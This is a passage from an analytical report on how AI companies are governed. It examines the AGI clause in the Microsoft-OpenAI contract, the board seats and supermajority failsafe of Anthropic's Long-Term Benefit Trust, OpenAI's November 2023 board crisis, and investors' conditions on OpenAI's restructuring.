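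Both chief executives had become dismissive of the concept of AGI before their companies signed a contract in October 2025 that still made several of Microsoft's rights depend on it. Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had played down self-declared AGI milestones in a podcast in February, as The Decoder points out.

### The October 2025 and April 2026 terms

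Microsoft (2025) announced a non-binding memorandum with OpenAI on September 11, 2025, and the definitive agreement followed on October 28. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, which *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* says gave Microsoft significant leverage over the terms. Microsoft received a roughly 27% stake and a much weaker AGI clause. The table compares the original term with the October terms (OpenAI, 2025) and the April terms, which OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published in identical lists.

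| | Before October 2025 | From October 28, 2025 | From April 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | The announced terms give nobody this role |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Pre-AGI technology only | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | Not published in full | Until AGI | None in the licence |
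| Microsoft's rights to research | Not published | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not in the announced list |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | On pre-AGI technology only | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of technical progress |

The panel protected Microsoft from a premature declaration of AGI, but on the published wording it could act only after OpenAI had made one, so it could not have checked whether OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it. Transformer noted that the companies had not explained how the panel would work or which definition it would use. If the panel had to apply the reported profit test, it would have needed accountants as well as AI researchers. Unless the contract stated the threshold in dollars, the test would also have needed new wording, because the same restructuring ended the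 profit caps and so removed the maximum return to OpenAI's earliest investors that had served as the threshold.

The October terms treated research separately from models and products. Research meant OpenAI's confidential development methods and any models it intended only for internal use or research. It excluded the architecture and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of other models, so Microsoft kept its rights to those. If AGI had been verified, Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity, its revenue share, and its access to OpenAI's methods and unreleased models, but it would have kept its rights to any AGI model that OpenAI put on the market. The October terms had therefore removed the original clause's central promise, that AGI would stay out of Microsoft's licence, six months before commentators declared that the clause had ended.

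Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before AGI was declared, its models would face limits on computing power. OpenAI said these limits were significantly higher than the computing power then used to train leading models, so they would have restricted Microsoft very little at first.

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion. In a joint statement with Microsoft that day, OpenAI (2026) said that Microsoft's licence remained exclusive and that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining whether AGI had been reached had not changed. The companies did not publish the definition.

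These terms lasted another two months. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft feared that this would breach their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that Microsoft objected but never took legal action. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the new terms themselves.

The April 27 amendment is the only one the companies announced in 2026, and their announcements do not mention AGI. The companies wrote that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft conclude from this phrase that the clause has ended. *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a Financial Times report in the Irish Times, also describes the clause as scrapped. OpenAI's *Our structure* no longer contains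 the passage about the board deciding when OpenAI has attained AGI.

Under the published terms, none of Microsoft's rights still depends on AGI. One of the clause's restrictions continues in another form, as Microsoft is losing access to frontier research without any finding of AGI. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was winding down transfers of frontier research IP, except for what Microsoft needs to commercialise its products. The full contract might still mention AGI, for example in limits on computing power, but the companies have disclosed no consequence of any such mention.

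The April terms still applied at the end of October 2026. Microsoft took in $10 billion, nearly 11% of its sales, from its agreements with OpenAI in the quarter ending September 30, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft did not separate the revenue share from OpenAI's payments for cloud services, and neither company has publicly confirmed the 20% rate.

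### What the clause protected

The original clause protected OpenAI from one investor, Microsoft. If Microsoft had demanded a system that the board considered AGI, OpenAI could have cited the contract and refused. This mattered because Microsoft had more money and computing power than any other investor and would have been under heavy pressure to sell such a system quickly.

The clause did not require OpenAI to handle AGI safely. After a declaration, OpenAI could have sold the system itself, licensed it to a different company or released it without testing. Neither Microsoft nor the public could have forced the board to declare AGI. An attorney general might have argued that the nonprofit was giving away a charitable asset by leaving AGI inside Microsoft's licence, but would have had to prove that the system was AGI, and the board would have had better access to the evidence.

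Like DeepMind's 2014 agreement with Google, the clause covered only AGI, so the power-grid model would have stayed within Microsoft's licence. OpenAI's board could have delayed its own release by nine months, but it is unclear from the published terms whether Microsoft would have had to wait too. A right to stop Microsoft from releasing models short of AGI would have been more useful than the AGI clause to a board that wanted to be cautious about such models.

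The clause gave OpenAI bargaining power, which it seems to have used to gain commercial freedom. In April 2026 Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights, accepted a cap on its revenue share, and let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider, including Amazon. As part of the exchange, OpenAI gave up the AGI clause, which it had described as reserving AGI for humanity. The announcements do not say whether the nonprofit's board, which had held the power to decide, voted on giving it up.

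### Certainty or control

A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and built products on OpenAI's models. It could not easily promise its customers that those products would last if OpenAI's board could vote to withdraw future models, based on a vague definition of AGI, and OpenAI could profit from the result. Fixed dates remove that risk for Microsoft and OpenAI's financial incentive to declare AGI. This also helps the mission somewhat, because few people would trust a declaration of AGI from a company that saves billions of dollars by making it.

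One argument for the original term is that Microsoft accepted it before investing most of that money, and could have asked for a lower price or a larger stake in return for the risk. Another is that the dates that replaced the clause are unrelated to what the technology can do. Under the announced licence, Microsoft would have the right to sell AGI for about five years if OpenAI built it in 2027, but no such right if OpenAI built it in 2033. If AGI could be as dangerous as OpenAI's founders feared, the number of companies that can deploy it matters, because each will have its own safety rules and face pressure from its own competitors. The October terms allowed Microsoft to use models after AGI only "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the companies did not define, and the April announcements do not repeat the condition.

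Microsoft's argument is convincing against a clause that OpenAI alone could trigger, but less so against one that outside experts would check. The companies could have kept AGI out of the licence and still given Microsoft much of the predictability it wanted, by publishing a definition of AGI and letting the expert panel decide when it had been reached, without waiting for OpenAI to declare it. Instead, in October they created the panel but let Microsoft keep its rights to AGI models, and in April they removed the remaining terms that depended on the panel's decision.

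## Anthropic's trust-held board seats, 2021 to September 2026

Anthropic sells investors ordinary stock with no cap on their returns, but it limits which directors they can elect. Its seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* (2024). They organised Anthropic as a PBC in 2021 and wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into that year's Series A investment documents. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. Anthropic meanwhile had lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan, which led to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust).

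When Anthropic closed its Series C round in 2023, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. The stock lets the Trust elect and remove a set number of directors but carries no other general voting rights. At the same time, Anthropic gave Series C and later investors a board seat of their own.

Anthropic thought that being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because its directors would still answer only to stockholders. It expected AI to bring unusually large harms and benefits to people who never deal with the company. It therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", one that could vote but had no financial stake.

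### The trustees

The Trust has five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms and hold no equity in Anthropic. They receive pay only for their time and service, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have elected their own successors. Before each election, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, as Morley and colleagues explain. The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably appropriate to their task. Anthropic may refuse if it needs to protect customers' confidential information or if providing the information would take clearly unreasonable effort.

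The Trust is a purpose trust whose aim mirrors Anthropic's. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances stockholders' returns, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public benefit. This duty does not rank safety above returns. Trustees who always put safety first would have about as much legal support as directors of a public benefit corporation who did the same.

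The trust agreement lets both Anthropic and groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough enforce the Trust's terms. Zach Stein-Perlman initially suspected that stockholders could use this right to subvert the Trust. In a later comment on Stein-Perlman (2024), *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he wrote that someone independent had told him the arrangement was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules. He had not verified this.

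Even if that is right, the arrangement does little to hold the trustees to the mission. If they ignored a reckless release, the only known parties who could sue them would be the company that released the model and investors who might have profited from it. Delaware's 2025 changes to its trust law let such enforcers help modify a trust out of court, which may give these parties more power unless the trust agreement provides otherwise.

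### Seats and notice

The Trust was to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three. The charter set the last step for May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The Trust gained the right to a second seat in July 2024. Anthropic met the fundraising condition before the 2027 date, so the Trust gained the right to a third seat, and with it a majority of the board, in November 2024, eight months after Amazon invested a further $2.75 billion.

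The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reads earlier charters as requiring either 61% of the directors or the investors' director to approve matters listed in an unpublished agreement. Three of five directors is only 60%, so the Trust's directors could not have settled those matters alone, despite their majority. Anthropic's charter, as amended in September 2026, no longer contains this rule, but loops thinks an unpublished investors' agreement probably still gives the investors' director some powers.

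Anthropic must also notify the Trust before certain actions. Under the 2024 charter, the Trust gets five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a 2% threshold, though he did not know how much that would burden the company. The current charter also requires notice before Anthropic transfers a sufficiently capable model. The notice requirement does not let the trustees block an action, so they would have to use the notice period to persuade the board or replace directors.

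The trustees could not order a nine-month delay to the power-grid model either. They could ask for the safety staff's report and tell their elected directors that they expected a delay. If those directors voted for release anyway, the trustees could replace them, and a new majority could dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic does not expect the Trust to intervene in everyday decisions. Its example of the Trust's role is making sure that executives have reason to check future models for catastrophic risks, rather than caring above all about being first to market.

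### Can stockholders override the Trust?

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the Trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees' consent.

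Anthropic calls the last of these a "failsafe". Neither account gives the size of the supermajority, but Stein-Perlman found thresholds in the charter. Stockholders can meet them either class by class or in a single count of all voting power. Both methods exclude non-voting preferred stock, and the single count also excludes the Trust's own votes.

| Approval needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
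|---|---|---|
| **Class by class:** founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| **Or a single count:** all voting power | 75% | 85% |

Under the 2024 charter, at least 75% of the board must also approve an amendment to the provisions on Class T stock. On a board of five, that means four votes, so any two of the Trust's three directors could block an amendment.

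These thresholds seem to describe the failsafe, but loops found no provision in the 2026 charter that lets other stockholders override the Trust. Converting Class T stock into ordinary common stock would end the Trust's power over the board, but the charter requires the Trust's consent for this, as well as a supermajority of several share classes. loops concludes that any way to dismantle the Trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October 2026.

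The two readings conflict less than they appear to. In a 2024 footnote, Stein-Perlman noted that Class T stock seemed to last until the Trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not weaken the holder's rights before then. He thought this reading "seems crazy" and set it aside, but it is close to what loops found two years later. If both readings are right, the charter requires a supermajority in addition to the Trust's consent, and this would stop friendly trustees from giving their seats away.

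The failsafe would then work through the Trust itself. For example, the trust agreement might let a supermajority of stockholders dissolve the Trust or replace its trustees, and whoever took over the Class T stock could give the consent the charter requires. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes such a power, a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of investors get rid of the Trust. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the October 2026 prospectus also provides for the possibility that Class T stock no longer exists.

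Morley and colleagues write that the trust agreement, the charter and the related contracts share one "harmonized" set of amendment procedures. The trust agreement's threshold is therefore probably the same as the charter's, which would make it 85% on a single count since November 2025. This inference assumes that Anthropic did not change the figures between the 2024 charter and the listing. The listing brought new share classes for founders and employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the arrangement as letting these two groups together overrule the Trust.

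### How non-voting shares change the count

A threshold of 85% sounds nearly impossible to reach, but it applies to votes and not to ownership. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares apart from those its trust holds. The founders own 80, venture investors own 520 and business partners own 400. If every share has a vote, overriding the trust takes

$$0.85 \times 1{,}000 = 850 \text{ votes},$$

and the venture investors cannot do it without the partners. If the partners' shares have no votes, it takes only

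$$0.85 \times 600 = 510 \text{ votes}.$$

The venture investors could now override the trust on their own with 52% of the stock, even if the founders and the partners both objected.

A small change in the holdings reverses this result. If the founders own 100 shares and the venture investors 500, the investors are ten votes short, and the founders can block them with a tenth of the stock. If the partners' shares carried votes, the founders would need more than 150 shares to block the investors. Non-voting stock therefore gives every voting holder more power, whichever side they are on.

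Sales of non-voting stock can change the vote count again. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes non-voting Class N stock, which is held mainly by strategic business partners and generally gains votes when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it. If the partners in the first example sold 200 of these shares to a pension fund, there would be 800 votes and the threshold would be 680. The venture investors would then need 160 of the fund's votes to reach it.

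Stein-Perlman had worried that Amazon and Google might hold enough of Anthropic to help reach a supermajority, but non-voting stock does not count toward one. He tried to work out who held the votes but concluded that there was not enough public information, partly because only some Series C shares carry votes.

### Appointments and vacancies

Under a 2023 plan, the Trust was to elect its first director that autumn, but Anthropic did not announce one until May 2024.

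| Date | Directors elected by the Trust | Trustees |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson |
| December 2023 | | Matheny leaves |
| April 2024 | | Christiano leaves |
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent | |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | |
| January 2026 | | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joins; Bahl and Robinson leave |
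| By April 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former White House official | Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, has joined |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | |
| July 2026 | | Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve, joins |

*Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (Advanced Television, 2025) gives the date of Hastings's appointment, and *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the date of Bernanke's. The date of the January changes comes from Anthropic (2026). Anthropic did not say in its announcement who had appointed Liddell. loops infers that it was the Trust, because other stockholders had elected the directors in all the remaining seats.

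The Trust's directors became a majority of the board on April 14, 2026, according to Parallax's *The Trust*, an anonymous blog post. By then the Trust had been entitled to elect a majority for about 17 months. The post is a weak source and names only three of the four directors it counts, leaving out Liddell, but its date fits loops's description of a seven-seat board with four seats for the Trust.

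The majority lasted only until Kreps resigned in May. The Trust had not replaced him by October 7, so the board had three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by other stockholders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister, Daniela Amodei; and Yasmin Razavi. If such a board splits evenly, the charter lets the chief executive break the tie, provided he is a director and has no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei could therefore have outvoted the Trust's three directors on the power-grid model if Daniela Amodei and Razavi had supported him.

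The prospectus describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, which remains accurate with a seat empty. The trustees could restore their majority of sitting directors at any time by filling that seat. The Trust had also been short of trustees. In mid-2024 it had not replaced Matheny or Christiano, and Parallax lists only three trustees in April 2026.

### The February 2026 change to the scaling policy

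Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. A rewritten version took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

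Anthropic consults the trustees on such changes, but their formal role is advisory and the board decides. The trustees also receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before Anthropic releases it. There appears to be no public record of what the trustees advised about the February rewrite or how the directors they had elected voted.

By Parallax's dating, the Trust's directors became a majority seven weeks after the new policy took effect, so they could not have blocked it alone. But the Trust had been able to elect a majority since November 2024, and its directors were in the minority partly because it had not yet done so. The announcements since February do not include the removal of any director.

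The pause pledge was also easier to drop than a charter term would have been, because the board can rewrite a company policy by its own vote, while a charter amendment also needs stockholder approval. If Anthropic had put the pledge in its charter and required the Trust's consent to change it, the trustees could have blocked the rewrite without a majority on the board.

### Is the Trust powerless?

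Stein-Perlman made the charge before he had seen the charter, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on his site AI Lab Watch. He argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. He added that stockholders might never have to use the failsafe, because trustees who feared losing their powers would avoid provoking them. He also treated Anthropic's secrecy about the thresholds as evidence, because he could hardly imagine how publishing them would hurt the company unless they were low enough to make the Trust look weak.

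The thresholds turned out to be fairly high, and Stein-Perlman tentatively called them "super reasonable" after studying the shareholdings as far as he could. He had never argued that the Trust should have as much power as possible, and he accepted that someone might need to step in if it collapsed or abused its position. His objection to the secrecy still applied in October 2026. As loops points out, the Trust also seems to be a party to an unpublished voting agreement, which could commit it to electing directors in certain ways.

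Morley and colleagues, who helped design the Trust, defend the failsafe as a precaution because the Trust is an experiment. The trustees choose their own successors, so without the failsafe stockholders would have no way to correct a Trust that went badly wrong. The required supermajority rises over time because Anthropic should need fewer corrections as it gains experience, and because the commitment matters more as its technology becomes more powerful.

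Fried and Reiter think the failsafe makes the Trust workable. They cite Ben & Jerry's as a warning, arguing that its independent directors cost Unilever's investors a great deal and still failed to stop sales in the West Bank. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they judge Anthropic much less likely to have a similar crisis, because its trustees are closer to investors' interests and have less power over investors. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that trustees would back off if investors really disliked their plans, because "they don't want to be thrown out". He added that nobody had yet tested the arrangement.

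Fried predicts almost the same result as Stein-Perlman, but welcomes it. If they are right, the Trust can prevail when the mission costs investors a moderate amount, but is weakest when the cost is very large. That is awkward for Anthropic, which says it needs the Trust mainly for "extreme events". The trustees would still have some time to act, because assembling a supermajority is slow. Stockholders angry about a nine-month delay might still be collecting votes when the delay ended.

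The Trust can replace most of the board without going to court, so "powerless" is too strong a description. Its slowness in appointing directors is a better reason to doubt it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. No Trust-appointed director had been announced at that point.

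The people the Trust has chosen since then also suggest that it takes a cautious view of its job. All four directors came from senior posts in business or government, and none of the trustees who joined after Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has a background in technical safety work. Mowshowitz calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Shah, the Trust's chair, said it appointed Hastings for his leadership experience, philanthropy and interest in AI's effects on society. Those are sensible qualifications for overseeing a large company, but a director deciding whether to hold back the power-grid model would depend heavily on what Anthropic's own staff reported about the danger.

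## OpenAI's board against its investors, November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday, November 17, 2023, starting a crisis that worried Anthropic's investors. By the following Tuesday, the board had agreed to take him back. OpenAI's investors got the result they wanted, although none had a vote on either decision and none is known to have sued.

Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in 2026. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 court documents and warned that they are a partial record filed to support Musk's claims.

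### What the board could do alone

Four of the six directors voted for the dismissal: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. They needed no investor's consent, although Microsoft reportedly owned 49% of the operating company, other investors and employees another 49%, and the nonprofit only 2% (Reuters, *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing*, 2023).

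Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board. It learned of the board's decision to fire Altman 10 to 15 minutes before he did, from Mira Murati rather than a director. Murati, the technology chief whom the board had picked as interim chief executive, phoned Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott. According to Lopatto (2026), Toner testified that the directors had taken no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers.

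An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the exhibits, shows that Microsoft's investment came with approval rights over "Major Decisions". These included changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval required a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. Early commentary therefore went too far in describing the investors as powerless. For example, the columnist Matt Levine, whom Fortune (2023) quoted in November 2023, wrote that the board had "all the governance rights, and the investors have none".

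Nothing in that list covers the choice of a chief executive, and the board could also have delayed the power-grid model for nine months without asking anyone. That weekend, however, after dismissing Altman, the directors met Anthropic to discuss a proposal for it to merge with OpenAI and take over the leadership, as Sutskever confirmed in testimony covered by Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Microsoft could have refused the merger if its approval rights applied to such a deal.

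In March 2019, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a safer developer at its investors' expense. The memo also makes that statement less credible, because only months later OpenAI gave its largest investor a say over any merger.

### The lawsuits investors considered

OpenAI's venture investors included Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. Some were exploring legal action against the directors, according to Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*. One of her sources expected several firms to share the cost. Most had invested that April by buying existing shares in a $300 million tender offer that valued OpenAI at $29 billion. The purchase gave them a share of profits but no control. It was unclear what the firms would have alleged.

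Paul Weitzel, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Reuters that investors would have a "weak case" against OpenAI's directors. He thought OpenAI's use of an LLC might also shield the directors from investors. Minor Myers of the University of Connecticut said, "There is nobody exactly who is in the seat of an injured investor."

The operating agreement explains his remark. In it, investors had already waived any duty the company had to seek a profit for them, and had agreed that a nonprofit would control the company.

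Investors in an ordinary company would probably have lost such a suit too. Weitzel pointed out that companies are allowed to make business decisions that backfire, including dismissing their founders, as Apple did with Steve Jobs in the 1980s. Venture investors usually rely instead on board seats or votes, which are much more useful and might have let them stop the dismissal or replace the directors. OpenAI's structure denied its investors that power, which mattered more than the waiver of profit.

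### Staff, shares and computers

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). If all of them had left, the board would have controlled a company with 23 employees. The signers demanded that the three directors still holding out reverse the dismissal and resign.

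Microsoft made the threat believable. On Saturday evening its president, Brad Smith, had papers ready to create a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Late on Sunday, after the board had again refused to reinstate Altman, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. This was closer to a standing offer than the completed hire described in press reports, and Nadella later said under oath that it "was definitely not my preferred thing".

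He also confirmed that Microsoft had put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. That was nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI. Spread across the whole staff, it comes to

$$\frac{\$25\text{ billion}}{770} \approx \$32\text{ million each.}$$

Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The offer made the employees' threat far more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Nadella's account of his motives is compatible with hers. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* quotes him as saying, "We wanted to hang on to the band," and he told the court that he feared the staff would scatter to competitors.

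The employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, possibly with others, had offered to buy their shares at a valuation of $86 billion, about three times the April figure. Fortune (2023) reported that the sale was due to end in early December, that no money had changed hands, and that the deal was "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, key employees' shares would have been worth $10 million or more per person. The sale was to go ahead after Altman returned, according to the headline of The Information's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*.

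Aprill and colleagues therefore thought the letter might have meant more if its signers had not stood to gain financially. That is a fair reason to give the letter less weight, but not to ignore it. Employees could want the money and also sincerely think the board had made a mistake, and nobody can separate these motives using only a list of signatures. Fortune assumed employees would lose money by moving to Microsoft. The $25 billion estimate suggests Microsoft was prepared to make up much of the loss, but it is unclear how many employees knew this when they signed.

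OpenAI could not easily have rebuilt elsewhere, because it relied on Microsoft for computing power. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that it had depended on a single provider three years earlier. In January 2023, Altman told Nadella that ChatGPT had reached capacity at 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Sutskever told the court that without funding, "there is no big computer."

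There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's computers in November 2023. Microsoft had reason not to, because it stood to lose a great deal if OpenAI collapsed. Nadella testified to a "massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reports, because Microsoft had given OpenAI scarce computing power that its own AI teams could have used. A Microsoft memo from January 2023 projected a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment, with a 20% yearly increase from 2025, which also supports press reports about OpenAI's rising profit cap. But with OpenAI's staff, the computers and its existing licences, Microsoft could have continued much of the work, while the board would have been left with very little.

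### Choosing the new directors

On Tuesday Altman discussed candidates for a new board by text with Nadella, Scott and Smith. The court first released the messages with the names blacked out, and GeekWire published many of them after Nadella testified. Scott gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". Nadella acknowledged he had objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

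GeekWire describes Microsoft's influence as close to a "shadow veto", but Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board even though Smith considered him too risky. Altman had replied to Smith's concern by saying that he would accept Summers and asking whether Microsoft could too. Nadella testified that OpenAI's side had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Nadella's views. Bret Taylor, who became chairman, said that the outgoing directors had technically appointed the new ones, according to Luciano-Adams. Legally, the decision was theirs, but they made it under the threat of losing almost the entire staff.

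The first new board consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman regained his board seat only in 2024, and Taylor was to handle the investigation into Altman's dismissal. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board in March 2024.

When asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem. As a Microsoft executive, he had no duty to think otherwise. The omission is harder to defend for the nonprofit's directors, whose legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefited humanity.

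In December 2023, Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, opened an inquiry into whether Microsoft had gained de facto control of OpenAI. The CMA believed Microsoft had held "material influence", a weaker form of control, since 2019, and Microsoft acknowledged this. The regulator closed the case for lack of jurisdiction in March 2025, according to the law firm Macfarlanes, so it evidently did not establish that Microsoft had gained de facto control.

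### Did the investor terms work?

In a narrow sense, the terms worked. They were meant to protect the nonprofit's decisions from investors' legal claims, and the lawyers who commented at the time thought they would. The board dismissed a chief executive whom its investors badly wanted to keep, and gave the largest investor a few minutes' notice. No investor could reverse the decision by a vote or had a good chance of doing so in court. Levine also conceded that the directors could technically keep running OpenAI forever.

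Levine then asked what the point of controlling OpenAI would be if everyone had left. The terms did not help the directors keep staff. Employees had signed the same agreement as the investors, but it only limited what they could claim from the company and did not oblige them to stay. No known term barred Microsoft from recruiting them. Such a term might have slowed the revolt, but it would not have stopped staff from leaving for Google or a new company started by Altman.

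Investors also had influence through money they had not yet paid. Thrive could abandon the share sale without breaking any promise to put the mission first. Microsoft had similar influence in 2022, when Murati recorded a $100 million revenue target as the most-cited goal inside OpenAI. She testified that Altman had told her reaching it was important to keep Microsoft's investments coming. OpenAI expanded its sales team. No clause about existing investments could have prevented this pressure, because a company that needs another $10 billion has to consider what the next investor wants.

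The terms therefore failed at the larger task of letting the board act on its own judgment, though they may never have been meant to do that. But a dismissal is an unusually severe test. If the board had instead delayed the power-grid model, Altman would have kept his job and the staff would have kept their shares, perhaps at a lower price. Some employees might have supported the delay. Toner denied that the directors had acted from "a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" and said the issue was whether they could supervise the company, so the episode provides no direct evidence of how staff would have reacted to a decision made for safety.

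Nadella blamed the directors rather than OpenAI's structure. They had announced only that Altman was not "consistently candid", and Nadella testified that they never gave him specifics. He called their handling of the firing "amateur city". The directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side before acting, and they gave Murati less than a day to prepare to run the company. Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

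The trial showed that the directors knew much more than they had said in public. At their request, Sutskever had compiled a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Toner described a pattern of behaviour that included resisting the board's oversight, according to Fortune (2026). She and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's launch, a year before the firing, from screenshots on social media. If employees had heard this on the Friday, they might have waited before taking sides.

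Murati and Sutskever knew much of the case against Altman, yet both signed the letter demanding his return. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. By Monday a person could accept every accusation and still sign, because otherwise nearly all the staff seemed likely to leave. To prevent this, the board would have had to explain the firing better before the staff began to organise. Even then, employees would have weighed its explanation against the share sale, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

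The structure made the poor explanation more likely. Directors who must keep investors' votes have to build support before they dismiss a popular chief executive. OpenAI's directors had no legal need to persuade anyone, so they could act in secret, and doing so lost them some of the support they needed three days later.

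## Funding that depended on removing OpenAI's terms, 2024 to 2025

Less than a year after Altman's return, investors began to write their influence over OpenAI into contracts. In October 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank, Thrive Capital, Khosla Ventures and others, at a valuation of $157 billion. Hu reports in *OpenAI closes $6.6 billion funding haul with investment from Microsoft and Nvidia* that the money depended on OpenAI becoming a for-profit company that the nonprofit's board no longer controlled and removing the cap on investors' returns.

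In October 2024, OpenAI accepted money on the condition that it remove both terms, which Altman had described to Congress in May 2023 as safeguards that kept the company focused on its mission.

### The October 2024 notes

The investors bought convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares once the borrower meets agreed conditions. If OpenAI changed its structure in time, the notes would become just over 4% of its shares, according to heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co*. That fits the price:

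$$\frac{\$6.6\text{ billion}}{\$157\text{ billion}} \approx 4.2\%.$$

OpenAI had two years to remove the terms. Hu's sources said that if it missed the deadline, investors could take their money back or renegotiate the valuation. A lower valuation would have given them more shares for the same money. The Peak, relaying a New York Times report, wrote that the money would convert to debt. The two accounts are compatible, because a convertible note remains a loan if it never converts to shares.

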